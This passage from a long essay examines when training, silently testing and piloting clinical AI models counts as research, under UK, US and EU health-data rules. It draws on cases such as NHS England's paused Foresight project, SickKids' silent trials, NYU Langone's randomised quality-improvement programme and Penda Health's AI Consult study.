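- Condition 9(2)(j), for research, may apply when the AI is solely for research.
- Condition 9(2)(i) may apply when the purpose is public health.

None of these descriptions clearly covers a hospital that trains a model for its own wards. The hospital would probably still use condition 9(2)(h), because the statute extends that condition to managing health services. The guidance would be more useful if it covered this case, which must be common.

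In its guidance, NHS England warns that removing names may not be enough to make records anonymous. A local area, a rare disease and a very young age could together identify a child, particularly one who has been in the news. The guidance also covers patients who have died, many of whom will be in the training data of a model that predicts death. The UK GDPR no longer protects their records, but the duty of confidentiality does. A team that collects data for research and then wants to use them to deliver care must tell people before the new use begins and find a legal basis for it. In December 2025, a health minister still referred to this guidance in a written answer to a parliamentary question (Merron, 2025, *Medical Records*).

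### Why American training often has no "human subjects"

In the US, much of the training on existing records is research but falls outside the Common Rule, because the investigators cannot readily tell whose records they are using.

Suppose the hospital replaces names with codes and agrees never to give the university the key. Training the model is still research, but it involves no human subjects, so the Common Rule requires neither consent nor review. In England, by contrast, the same university would need HRA approval even for anonymous records.

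HIPAA has its own, stricter test for whether records are de-identified, which a hospital can meet in two ways. It can remove eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most geographical detail and every date more precise than a year, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or it can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

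The rule about dates is a problem for a deterioration alert, which depends on the order and timing of events. The hospital can convert dates into hours since admission, or it can use a limited data set, which keeps dates and towns. HIPAA allows the hospital to share a limited data set for research without patients' authorisation if the recipient signs a data use agreement.

### Exemptions and health care operations

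Research on identifiable records involves human subjects, but the Common Rule often exempts it as secondary research, meaning research on information collected for another purpose. Two of the ways to qualify for this exemption are useful for training models.

The Common Rule offers two routes to using identifiable patient records for research without consent. In one, the researchers see the identifiable records but record what they need in a form that nobody can readily trace to a patient. They must not contact the patients or try to re-identify them. The other route applies when HIPAA already regulates the researchers' use of the records as research, health care operations or public health work. A hospital's own data scientists can use this route to train a model on fully identifiable records. They still need a basis under HIPAA, which for research is usually authorisation or a waiver.

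If a hospital trains a model only for its own wards, it can use patient records without authorisation under HIPAA's provision for health care operations. The Common Rule may still treat the project as research if producing general knowledge is a secondary aim. If the project only uses records, most of this conflict is resolved because research that HIPAA regulates as operations is exempt under the Common Rule.

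The hospital can also bring in a company as a "business associate", a contractor bound by a contract that HIPAA requires. The company may then use identifiable records to build the hospital's alert, but not to train a product for its other customers. However, the contract can permit the company to de-identify the records, and HIPAA does not restrict how the company uses the de-identified records. Because the rules protect people only while somebody can tell who they are, a company can train a commercial model on the records of a hospital's former patients without any patient's agreement or any committee's review.

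### Foresight and the limits of a research purpose

Classifying a project as research does not settle whether it may use a particular set of patient records. A public dispute about this arose in England in 2025 over Foresight, a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

Researchers at King's College London and University College London trained Foresight inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computing platform where approved researchers analyse records without removing them. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data or the model.

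Some of the records came from GPs. The health service began collecting these during the pandemic under a legal direction that, according to NHS England, "only applies to the collection and use of data for COVID-19 purposes". After the developers announced the model on 7 May 2025, the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) objected that they had not known about this use of GP data.

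The joint IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP asked NHS England to stop processing GP data for an AI project and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner. David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether "the correct processes were followed" (Pulse, *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*). Kamila Hawthorne, the RCGP's chair, said that GPs, as data controllers, wanted to be sure that nobody was using data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England paused the project on 29 May while its data protection officer reviewed it.

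#### How the project got its approval

In an answer of 30 June 2025, Merron explained how the researchers had obtained access. NHS Digital, which later merged into NHS England, had signed a data sharing agreement with a consortium of universities for research on COVID-19 and cardiovascular disease. An independent advisory group reviewed the agreement repeatedly between 2020 and 2022, and a group representing GPs advised on it twice. The agreement let the consortium approve individual projects itself, through an oversight committee that included a representative of the health service. Neither the original advisory group nor its successor reviewed those projects.

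Foresight was one of dozens of projects under this agreement, listed as a model of "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic". So the GP bodies had a chance to comment on the programme, but apparently not on training a generative model under it. I think this explains how NHS England could describe the approval as rigorous while GPs said nobody had told them.

#### The developers' case

The developers argue that a model meant to serve everyone has to be trained on data from the whole population, because smaller datasets tend to miss minority groups and people with rare diseases. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) presented the possible benefit as finding opportunities for early interventions that might save lives. The project also had substantial safeguards. The researchers worked on records without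 names, members of the public helped to approve the project, and both the data and the trained model stayed inside the secure environment.

Cathie Sudlow helped start the project while at Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity whose data science centre led the programme. In evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry, she said the training had been done "safely and well". She did not mention in that answer that the project had been on hold for almost a year. She acknowledged a risk in exporting such models, because their parameters may carry information about individuals, and she was not sure that anyone had entirely solved this.

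#### The critics' case

The fullest criticism comes from medConfidential, the campaign group that also complained about Streams. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), its complaint to the ICO, argues that a COVID-19 exception had grown into an exception for everything. It also disputes the claim that personal information had been stripped from the records. The developers had replaced names and NHS numbers with a code but kept each patient's events and their dates. A woman who has given birth three times almost certainly has a unique set of dates, so anyone who knew them could find the rest of her history. The ICO's guidance treats such coded data as personal data.

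medConfidential also pointed to what happened after the pause, when NHS England sent the consortium's other pending projects to its independent Advisory Group for Data. The group did not support most of them at first. This is reasonable evidence that the consortium's committee had applied a lower standard, although it doesn't show what the group would have decided about Foresight.

The critics' argument about purpose is stronger than their argument about secrecy. A conventional study of heart attacks after COVID-19 answers one question, and its result stays within the purpose for which the data was provided. Foresight was trained to predict any event in a medical history. Even if the researchers used it only to study the pandemic, it could be used for thousands of other questions, and NHS England listed expanding beyond COVID-19-related research among the team's aims. A model like this needs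 limits on its own use for as long as it exists, in addition to limits on the use of the data.

#### Where Foresight stands now

The project is still paused, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which discusses a preprint that the researchers published in August 2026. In the preprint, they wrote that they had trained several versions of the model and measured their performance before losing access, but had not yet asked to export any results. *The Adolescent Health Study* also reports that the ICO investigated, found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. medConfidential, a campaign group, disputes both points. Its version deserves some caution because the group is hostile and the investigation report does not seem to be public.

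medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has submitted Foresight for approval since the pause. Its authors propose that researchers test models inside the secure environment and take out only what they have learned, such as which patients do better on which drug. This would protect privacy, but it would also prevent hospitals from using the model unless they could run it there. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took a middle position, that such models should remain "under strict NHS control where they can be safely used".

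Ministers have since allowed more uses of the pandemic GP records. Directions made in 2026 let NHS England supply them to approved studies whose participants have consented. UK Biobank, a large volunteer study, gives 10 February as the date of the notice to GP practices. The BMA complained to Pulse that the government was expanding what had been "pandemic-only promises". The change doesn't cover Foresight, because the 57 million people in its data never consented.

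### What counts as scientific research under the 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it easier to count model training as research for data protection purposes, because its definition of research includes commercial work and technological development. Three lawyers at Stephenson Harwood explain in Privacy Laws & Business (2026) that an organisation that reuses personal data for research, with proper safeguards, no longer has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It may also be excused from telling each person about the reuse if that would take disproportionate effort, though the ICO still expects it to publish the information.

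The ICO's draft guidance of 2026 proposes four criteria for scientific research:

- The work aims at a meaningful improvement in science or technology that benefits the whole field.
- It follows a planned, documented and ethical method.
- It starts from genuine scientific or technical uncertainty. Commercial uncertainty is not enough.
- It produces knowledge that others can apply, although publication is not strictly necessary.

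The university should easily meet all four. The hospital would probably fail the first and the last if it wants a model only for its own wards. The company has a good claim to be doing research if it develops a new way to predict deterioration from sparse records. Its claim is weak if it fits a standard algorithm to another million patients and shares nothing it learns, because the uncertainty is then mostly about whether the model will sell, and nobody else can build on the result.

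Projects that qualify still face two limits. First, research under these provisions must not be used to inform decisions about the people whose data it uses, unless it is approved medical research. This could be a problem for a hospital if former patients return and it uses an alert partly trained on their records in their care. Second, the Act changed data protection law but not the duty of confidentiality, so a company that satisfies the ICO may still need section 251 support. The Act also would not have settled the Foresight dispute, because the COVID-19 limit came from the direction under which the health service collected the GP records.

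### The European Health Data Space

The European Union has gone further than the UK in naming model training as research. The European Health Data Space regulation, adopted in 2025, lists the purposes for which organisations may apply to reuse health records. One is scientific research related to health or care, which expressly covers developing products and services and the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including those in medical devices and AI systems. The research must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. Most of the rules on reuse apply from March 2029.

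A company can therefore apply on the same terms as a university, but it needs a permit from a public body and must work in a secure environment, from which it may download only non-personal data. It gets coded records only if anonymous ones would not serve its purpose. Patients can opt out, and the applicant must publish its results within 18 months of finishing. The regulation bans some uses, including marketing and decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance.

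This list is in some tension with the April 2026 draft guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. The guidelines set out six factors for recognising scientific research, including the researchers' independence and a contribution to society's general knowledge. As the lawyers note in Privacy Laws & Business, profit-making research can still qualify, but the British test is more permissive. A company training a proprietary alert would fit the Health Data Space's list more easily than the Board's six factors. To export their model, Foresight's developers would first have had to show that it contained no personal data, the same problem as in England.

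### Should a commercial purpose matter?

The HRA's definition of research does not depend on who profits, and the 2025 Act expressly covers commercial work. This is a sensible way to classify research, because a university may later license its published model to a company, and a company may publish everything it finds. Universities also rarely turn models into products that hospitals can buy and maintain, so someone else has to do it.

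The case for using people's records without asking them rests largely on the benefit to other patients, and secrecy reduces that benefit. Companies have a motive to keep what they learn secret, which is the best reason to treat commercial projects differently. But because the problem is secrecy, a university that refuses to share its model or methods has the same weakness in its case. The ICO's criterion of transferability deals with both.

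HIPAA generally forbids hospitals to sell identifiable records without the patients' authorisation, though a hospital that supplies them for research may charge a reasonable fee for preparing and sending them. Hospitals can sell de-identified records at any price. In Britain, people worry more often about whether the public gets a fair return. When Lord Drayson pressed Sudlow on this at the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, she suggested following UK Biobank, where drug companies have helped to pay for a shared resource without getting exclusive deals.

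Those questions concern the terms of access. The Confidentiality Advisory Group can weigh them when it considers the public interest, but they are poor grounds for deciding whether training is research. A project's commercial status is also a weak guide to whether people will accept it. Universities ran Foresight and no company could see the records, yet GPs objected because they had collected those records from their patients and learned only afterwards what the health service was doing with them.

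## Is it research to run a model on current patients without showing anyone the output?

After training a model, a careful team tests it on current patients without showing anyone the output. This test can count as research even though it leaves everyone's care unchanged, because the UK and US definitions depend mainly on a project's purpose. Institutions have classed similar tests differently.

### How a silent test works

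The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto makes silent testing a standard step. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital's PREDICT programme does this. Engineers connect the finished model to the hospital's working computer systems, and it makes predictions on the schedule it would follow in real use, such as every morning before ward rounds. Clinicians do not receive these predictions. Once the team knows the patients' outcomes, it compares them with the predictions. The clinical team then decides whether the model is accurate and useful enough to switch on.

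The length of the test depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. Nobody can check a prediction of death within six months until six months have passed. In one large test, Storey and colleagues ran a commercial chest X-ray model silently on 63,083 examinations in five NHS hospitals over 12 months, according to the blog post *The AI Bouncer at the X-Ray Club* (2026).

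Old records can mislead a team about when information became available. A nurse may take a patient's blood pressure at eight o'clock and enter it at ten. If the team tests a model on old records using the time of measurement, the model has the reading at nine, when it would not have had it on the ward. Yan and colleagues recommend using the time of entry. A silent test exposes the mistake, because a live model can only use what staff have already entered. The CHARTwatch team also discovered its unreliable database connections through silent testing.

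In an earlier SickKids project, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022, *The silent trial*) tested a model that read ultrasound scans of infants with swollen kidneys and predicted which of them would need surgery for a blockage. The model scored 0.90 (0.5 is chance) on scans held back from the original collection. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on 523 kidney scans from 150 children attending the clinic, without showing the predictions to the children's doctors. The score fell to 0.50, and the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

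The main problem was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. The team had suspected a change in the patients. The children were younger than those in the training data, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted. But adjusting the model for age and side raised the score only to 0.51. Converting the new images to JPEG raised it to 0.85. The team then retrained the model, and it scored 0.91 in a second silent test on 711 scans. Further tests on the original collection would not have revealed the format problem, because those images were all JPEGs.

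A silent trial cannot show whether a model improves care. In *Reimagining the future of paediatric care through AI*, SickKids describes a silent trial of models that choose tests for children in the emergency department before a doctor has seen them. The team expects the models to speed up care for over 22% of patients and save two to three hours on average. The silent trial can check whether the models choose suitable tests, but only live use can show whether children go home sooner.

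### The argument for research and the argument for quality assurance

The argument for calling this research is that nobody yet knows whether the model works, and the team is testing it systematically. The patients whose records it uses also gain nothing, because nobody treating them sees the output.

*A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) treats silent testing as the second of three stages of research. A team first explores existing data, then runs the model silently, and finally evaluates it prospectively in clinical care. The stages resemble those of drug development. In slides titled *Organizational ethics of AI integration in Health Institutions*, McCradden, a bioethicist who worked at SickKids, calls the silent trial "preclinical testing" and gives the hospital's ethics board a role in the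 analysis plan.

The lack of benefit to patients is good evidence that a silent test is not direct care, and it fits Caldicott's argument that nobody could rely on Streams during its tests. It is much weaker evidence that the test is research, because an audit of last year's waiting times doesn't benefit last year's patients either, and an audit is not research.

The argument for treating silent testing as quality assurance starts from the hospital's own responsibilities. Before a hospital buys a tool or switches it on, it needs to know whether the tool works with its scanners, record system and patients. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for the value of this kind of local evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. The best reason to repeat silent tests at every site is that a model's performance can depend on local conditions. But the more it does, the less one hospital's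 result applies to other hospitals, which is a reason to doubt that each test produces generalisable knowledge.

A few facts about the project usually make its purpose clear. A silent test is probably research if the tool is not yet on the market, if the team plans to revise the model and publish a method for others, or if several hospitals pool their results to find out whether such tools work. The SickKids kidney project fits this description well. The test is better described as quality assurance if a hospital is checking a finished product, has decided in advance what result would justify switching it on, and will stop testing once it has decided whether to do so.

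Hiding the output should not affect whether the work counts as research. It lowers the risk to patients, which is a good reason for lighter review, but the UK framework also covers research that leaves treatment unchanged. Hiding the output does remove one obstacle to calling the work service evaluation, since the rule against new interventions does not apply when the prediction cannot affect anyone's care.

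### How institutions have classed silent tests

Seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester classed their silent test as service evaluation, without formal ethics approval. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, report that the trusts ran Annalise, a commercial system, on 13,802 chest X-rays that GPs had requested in June and July 2024. The trusts wanted to choose which of the 124 kinds of finding it can detect should move an X-ray up the reporting queue. The team also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. The chosen settings flagged 96% of the cancer cases and 22% of the X-rays requested by GPs.

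Classifying the project as service evaluation is defensible because the product already had a CE mark, which allows its sale as a medical device, and every site has to choose settings before using it to prioritise X-rays. But the team also presents its method as reproducible and scalable, offers its spreadsheet tool to the rest of the NHS, and has supplied versions for both companies in a national AI programme. That comes close to the UK framework's definition of research. The team could have argued that its findings were local and that it shared only the method. Instead, Bramley and colleagues write that the trusts could approve the work as service evaluation because shadow mode was safe and changed no workflows, but those reasons concern risk and do not establish the project's purpose.

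Island Health, a health authority in British Columbia, would probably have sent the same test to an ethics board. Its guide for researchers, *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), adopts the three-stage pathway and notes that SickKids already follows it. The guide requires an ethics board to review a silent test at the intended site, even if another board has approved the earlier stages elsewhere. To limit paperwork, researchers can apply for the first stage and add the later ones to the same application.

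Island Health counts a project as quality improvement only when the risks and benefits of the intervention are already known, and it holds that for most clinical AI they are not. This rule is sensible for live use but fits silent testing less well, because the hospital has not yet intervened and is running the test partly to learn the risks.

American review boards have classified this kind of work in several ways. At the University of Wisconsin's health system, the review board treated a study that included a hidden test of a screening tool for opioid misuse as exempt research within a quality improvement initiative. For the test, a doctor and an informatics expert checked the tool against 100 patient encounters, choosing extra patients with recorded substance use. According to *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support*, the tool identified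 93% of the patients who were misusing opioids and correctly cleared 92% of the others. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* instead tells American teams to expect expedited review, in which one or more experienced board members examine the project without a full meeting.

The University of Utah's board went further when the Huntsman Cancer Institute evaluated a model built by the company Flatiron Health. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction* reports that the board decided the project was quality improvement and needed no oversight. The evaluation was broader than a silent test, because the institute was assessing whether the tool could help staff find patients for a hospital-at-home programme.

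No agreed standard settles these differences. A July 2026 review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reports that Tikhomirov and colleagues surveyed the literature on silent trials this year and found inconsistent terms, uneven reporting and no formal guidance. McCradden, who leads the CANAIRI project to develop such guidance, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that silent trials should become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. If they do become mandatory, classing every silent test as research would send many routine checks to ethics committees.

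Ethics boards might also miss the most important risk. *Institutional Review Board Approval*, by Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, points out that under the Common Rule, American boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A silent test puts few of its own patients at risk, but a badly designed one may lead a hospital to switch on a model that fails a particular group. The board could approve the test as minimal risk without examining that danger closely.

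### What if the hidden model spots a danger that staff have missed?

Suppose a silent deterioration model flags a patient at two in the morning. The nurses haven't noticed anything wrong, and the patient dies before the ward round. Months later, the team evaluating the model counts the flag as a correct prediction.

Whether the hospital did wrong depends on how far the flag could be trusted at the time. During a silent test, the team does not yet know whether the model's warnings are reliable. In the first SickKids kidney test they were useless, and passing them on would have meant telling every child's family that surgery was likely. Even a model that works as hoped can raise many false alarms. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that produces 494 alerts in ten months, of which 154 are correct.

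Ignoring a tool's output becomes harder to justify as the evidence for the tool improves. A hospital testing an established product has better reason to believe its warnings than a university testing a new model, but the same facts make the hospital's silent test look more like quality assurance.

Existing guidance gives teams little help. The children's and women's research ethics board at the University of British Columbia asks applicants how they will handle incidental findings. Its examples in *Research Ethics Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Application Submission Checklist* (2026) include accidental re-identification and unexpected information about race or income, but not a missed diagnosis. *Transforming sepsis management* warns that silent deployment complicates informed consent when clinicians could act on the hidden information. Hospitals still have to choose a rule for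 such cases, and they have three main options.

| Rule | What happens to a worrying alert | Effect on the test | Effect on its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Nobody sees it until the test ends | None | None |
| Delayed review | A clinician checks it after staff have made their own assessment | Small, if the team records the original assessment first | The review resembles audit; recalling a patient is care |
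| Unmasking | A clinician checks serious alerts at once and warns the ward if the patient's record supports them | Changes some outcomes, so the team must analyse those patients separately | Becomes live testing |

Acting on alerts distorts the results because it changes the outcomes the model is supposed to predict. In the SickKids test, the outcome was surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions and operated on more of the children the model flagged, the model would have looked more accurate than it was. When staff act on a deterioration alert, the model usually looks less accurate than it is. Nurses who respond early may prevent a collapse, and the useful warning then counts as a false alarm.

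Acting on alerts can also undermine the basis on which a project was approved. The Manchester trusts agreed to a service evaluation because the output would not influence care. An American team relying on the exemption that bars re-identification would break its terms if it traced the patient behind an alarming prediction.

Delayed review suits diseases that develop slowly. If the software marks a possible tumour that the radiologist did not report, a second reading two weeks later could still help the patient. The Manchester team anonymised the output before analysis, so it could not easily arrange this. A hospital that wants to recall patients needs to keep a secure link between each prediction and the patient. The team also assumed that 1% of the GP referrals had a detectable cancer. This avoided following up 13,802 X-rays, but the team could not tell whether the software had caught any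 cancers that radiologists missed.

When a patient may collapse within hours, delayed review is useless, so the team must either unmask the alert immediately or not act on it. Not acting is acceptable for an unproven model if ordinary care continues and nobody is watching the output. The team should set dates for checking the results, and end the silent phase early if the model is clearly finding patients whom staff miss. Immediate unmasking requires a clinician to be available day and night, and a hospital that trusts the alerts enough to pay for this is probably ready to plan a live test.

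Staff also need to know what to do if they learn by accident that a patient is in danger. An engineer checking the data feed might notice a dangerously high potassium result that nobody has treated. The blood result is evidence of danger whatever the model predicts, so the engineer should tell the ward, and the team should keep a record of the warning.

### Consent, notice and opting out

Most silent tests need identifiable records at least part of the time, because the team has to match each prediction to what later happened to the same patient. At SickKids, research on existing records needs ethics review if it involves "any form of identifier", according to the hospital's *Research Ethics Board* page. In the US, a silent test should often qualify for a waiver of consent, because it puts patients at little risk.

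A silent test is not direct care, so a British hospital that lets people outside the care team see confidential records for the test needs explicit consent or section 251 support, whether or not it calls the test research. It can avoid this requirement by keeping the identifiable data within the care team and giving the analysts only anonymous results.

Whether it is practicable to ask for consent depends on the test. A specialist clinic that sees 150 children in five months could ask each family during a visit. Seven trusts could hardly ask the thousands of people GPs send for chest X-rays in two months, and those who answered might differ from those who did not.

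There is little evidence of what patients would think of silent testing. Kwong and colleagues surveyed families after their clinic visits, and 68% of the 44 who responded supported the use of AI in their child's care. Those who did not support it worried that AI would replace contact with the doctor, or said they knew too little about it. Some of them might accept a silent test because it does not affect contact with the doctor, but the survey asked about using AI in care and did not ask about testing it on records.

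A hospital that does not ask patients for permission should at least tell them about the test. The Royal Free failed to do this before testing Streams. A useful notice would name the tool and the company that supplies it, state that the results will not affect care during the test, and explain how to object. Notifying patients does not by itself give the hospital a legal basis for using their records.

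Offering an opt-out is easy when the hospital controls the data feed, because it can exclude a patient's record before the model runs without changing the patient's care. But if many people from one group opt out, the test will provide less evidence of how the model performs for that group, so the team should count the exclusions and report them with the results.

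## When does a live pilot become a trial?

Once a hospital shows a model's output to staff, the tool can change what happens to patients. Suppose a hospital with twelve wards has finished silently testing a deterioration alert. It could switch the alert on in every ward at once, start with two wards, or choose wards at random. That choice determines how much anyone can learn from the pilot and strongly influences whether an ethics committee has to approve it.

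### What each design can show

Switching the alert on everywhere is the quickest option. Staff can report faults and the hospital can count how often nurses respond, but without a comparison group it cannot tell whether patients do better.

A before-and-after study compares results from the months before the switch with results from the months after. Its weakness is that other changes over that time can also affect the results. For example, a hospital may buy an alert because it has had an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without the alert.

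A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) shows how large this error can be. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, tested two AI scribes, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. They randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of the scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Physicians with Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from four and a half minutes. But the control group also got 18 seconds faster without a scribe, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. A before-and-after study would have attributed all 41 seconds to Nabla. Compared with the control group, Nabla reduced writing time by 9.5%, and DAX had no clear effect.

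Many studies of AI scribes have no control group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among clinicians in six US health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The clinicians had volunteered, and some of the fall may reflect their hopes for the tool.

A staggered rollout gives better evidence, because wards still waiting for the tool can serve as a comparison. CHARTwatch began with a staggered rollout. However, managers tend to start with their most enthusiastic staff, who might have improved without the tool.

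Randomizing the order removes that problem. In a "stepped-wedge" trial, each group moves from usual practice to the new tool on a randomly assigned date, and analysts compare the groups that have it with those still waiting. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, used this design for an AI scribe, as Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. It divided 66 clinicians into three waves over 24 weeks. The health system could not train everyone at once, and the design guaranteed that everyone would eventually get the scribe. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, reports that the scribe reduced documentation time by about 22 minutes a day and lessened work exhaustion.

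Before its trial, UW Health worked with 20 clinicians for three and a half months to fix faults in the tool. During that phase, a change to the note template cut the accuracy of diagnostic coding from 79% to 35%, and the team had to redesign the template. Separating the two phases was sensible, because a team that keeps changing a tool during a trial will struggle to say what it tested.

The remaining option is to keep a control group throughout. The hospital can randomise patients, clinicians or wards. Randomising patients usually requires the fewest people, but it fails if staff carry habits from one group to the other. Randomising clinicians reduces this problem, although clinicians still talk to each other and patients on a ward see several of them. Randomising wards suits an alert that a whole team responds to, but a hospital with twelve wards has only twelve to compare, so chance differences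 between them can hide the tool's effect.

The table applies when the hospital wants results only for its own use. If the hospital also wants to produce knowledge for other hospitals, any of these designs can be research.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness | Likely UK class | Likely US class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-on for all | Faults, and how staff use the tool | No comparison | Service improvement | Quality improvement |
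| Before-and-after | Whether results changed | Other causes of the change | Service improvement | Quality improvement |
| Staggered, order chosen by managers | Differences between early and late wards | Early wards may be unusual | Service improvement | Quality improvement |
| Staggered, order drawn by lot | The tool's effect during the rollout | No control group by the end | Probably research | Either |
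| Random allocation with a lasting control group | The tool's effect on outcomes | Cost, and spillover between groups | Research | Usually research; quality improvement for some low-risk changes |

### Randomisation as a test for research

Under the Health Research Authority's rules, only research may assign treatment randomly, so a British hospital cannot randomise patients to an alert and call the project service evaluation.

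A hospital could not call its pilot of a new alert "service evaluation", even if it randomised no one, because the alert is not yet well established in the service. If the pilot isn't research, the best remaining label is "service improvement". So the hospital can switch on the alert for every patient without research approval, provided the hospital is not seeking knowledge for use elsewhere.

The rule is less clear when nobody allocates individual patients. A hospital that draws lots to decide which ward's nurses to train first could argue that it is only scheduling the training. But it draws lots to make the comparison more reliable, and a reviewer could reasonably treat that as evidence of research. The hospital should ask the HRA before it starts.

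American review boards usually treat randomisation as only one of several signs of a research purpose, so a randomised project can still count as quality improvement.

### NYU Langone's randomised quality improvement

NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, has made the most deliberate use of that freedom. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) explains why it began randomized testing. The hospital system was showing doctors millions of alerts a year, making about 19,000 calls to patients who had left hospital, and sending thousands of reminder letters. These and similar programmes cost more than a million dollars, and staff had "no real idea" whether any of them worked.

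The team completed ten randomised projects in its first year. Several showed that a familiar programme was achieving nothing:

- Calls after discharge made no difference to readmissions or patients' ratings among 3,267 patients.
- Letters about overdue preventive care had no effect among 3,457 patients. Stopping them would save $25,000 a year.
- Community health workers in the emergency department did not change later use of acute care among 2,314 patients.
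- A redesigned flu vaccination alert did no better than the old one. The project covered 1,028 hospital stays and 91,168 alerts, or almost 90 alerts per stay, and revealed that the alert was appearing in operating theatres.
- An alert about smoking worked best when it told doctors that they could bill for counselling. The team estimated that using this version everywhere would lead to 1,842 more patients a year getting a prescription to help them quit.

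The methods were often simple. For the discharge calls, the team removed everyone with an even medical record number from the callers' list. The flu project's design was flawed because the software randomised patients, so almost every nurse saw both versions of the alert. In the smoking project, the team randomised whole medical practices instead.

NYU's review board agreed that the programme was quality improvement. Staff involved in patients' care ran the projects to improve care locally, and they promptly adopted changes that worked. The risks were minimal, the projects promoted practices that doctors already recommended, and the lessons would probably be specific to NYU.

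The last of these reasons is the least convincing. Horwitz and colleagues published their results in a leading medical journal and planned to publish most of the later ones, and any American hospital could try mentioning billing in its smoking alert. The low risk and the use of accepted practices are much better reasons, because every patient in the smoking project saw a doctor who got the same sensible recommendation from the computer.

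The programme gives neither patients nor clinicians a chance to opt out. The team prefers to randomise programmes that cannot reach everyone, to avoid depriving people of help. The community health workers had been enrolling only 7% of eligible patients, so choosing patients at random did not reduce the number who got help.

Horwitz and colleagues say that a project testing whether a clinical intervention is itself safe or effective should be a clinical trial. A new deterioration alert belongs in that group, because nobody yet knows whether acting on its predictions helps. Once good trials have shown that it does, comparing two wordings of the alert would fit the NYU model.

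By March 2020 the NYU Langone group had finished 15 trials and was working with 16 departments, according to Healthcare Innovation's *NYU Langone Health Uses Randomization to Study Quality Improvement* (2020). NYU Langone's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab* lists a 2025 paper on text reminders for children's vaccinations. The paper's subtitle describes the work as a "randomised controlled quality improvement project", but the HRA's rules do not obviously allow quality improvement projects to be randomised.

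### Two randomised studies of one tool in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check what the clinician enters in the patient's record. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red pop-up shows a warning that the clinician must read before continuing.

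*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of two randomised studies. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which group each came from, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

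The effect on patients was less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the records, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better note-taking.

#### Quality improvement with an ethics review

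Korom and colleagues call this a quality improvement study, but it had approval from the ethics committee of Amref Health Africa, a health charity, and a national research licence. They class Penda's rollout, including the random assignment, as quality improvement, and Penda and OpenAI's analysis of it as research. OpenAI, which funded the study, describes the two together in its announcement as a "quality improvement research project".

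The committee did not require new consent from patients. It reasoned that the research did not change the care patients would get during the rollout and used only routine data without names. Penda's general consent form already covered research with such data and follow-up calls. The team left out the 22% of eligible visits where patients had not agreed to the form, although those patients still saw clinicians Penda had randomly assigned.

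This division of the project is a little too convenient. Random assignment allowed the researchers to credit the tool with the fall in errors, and the committee's approval number dates from 2024, before the rollout began. But Penda also had its own reason to randomise, since it needed to know whether the tool worked before giving it to everyone. The committee reviewed the study in any case, and that review matters more than what the authors called it.

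#### The follow-on trial

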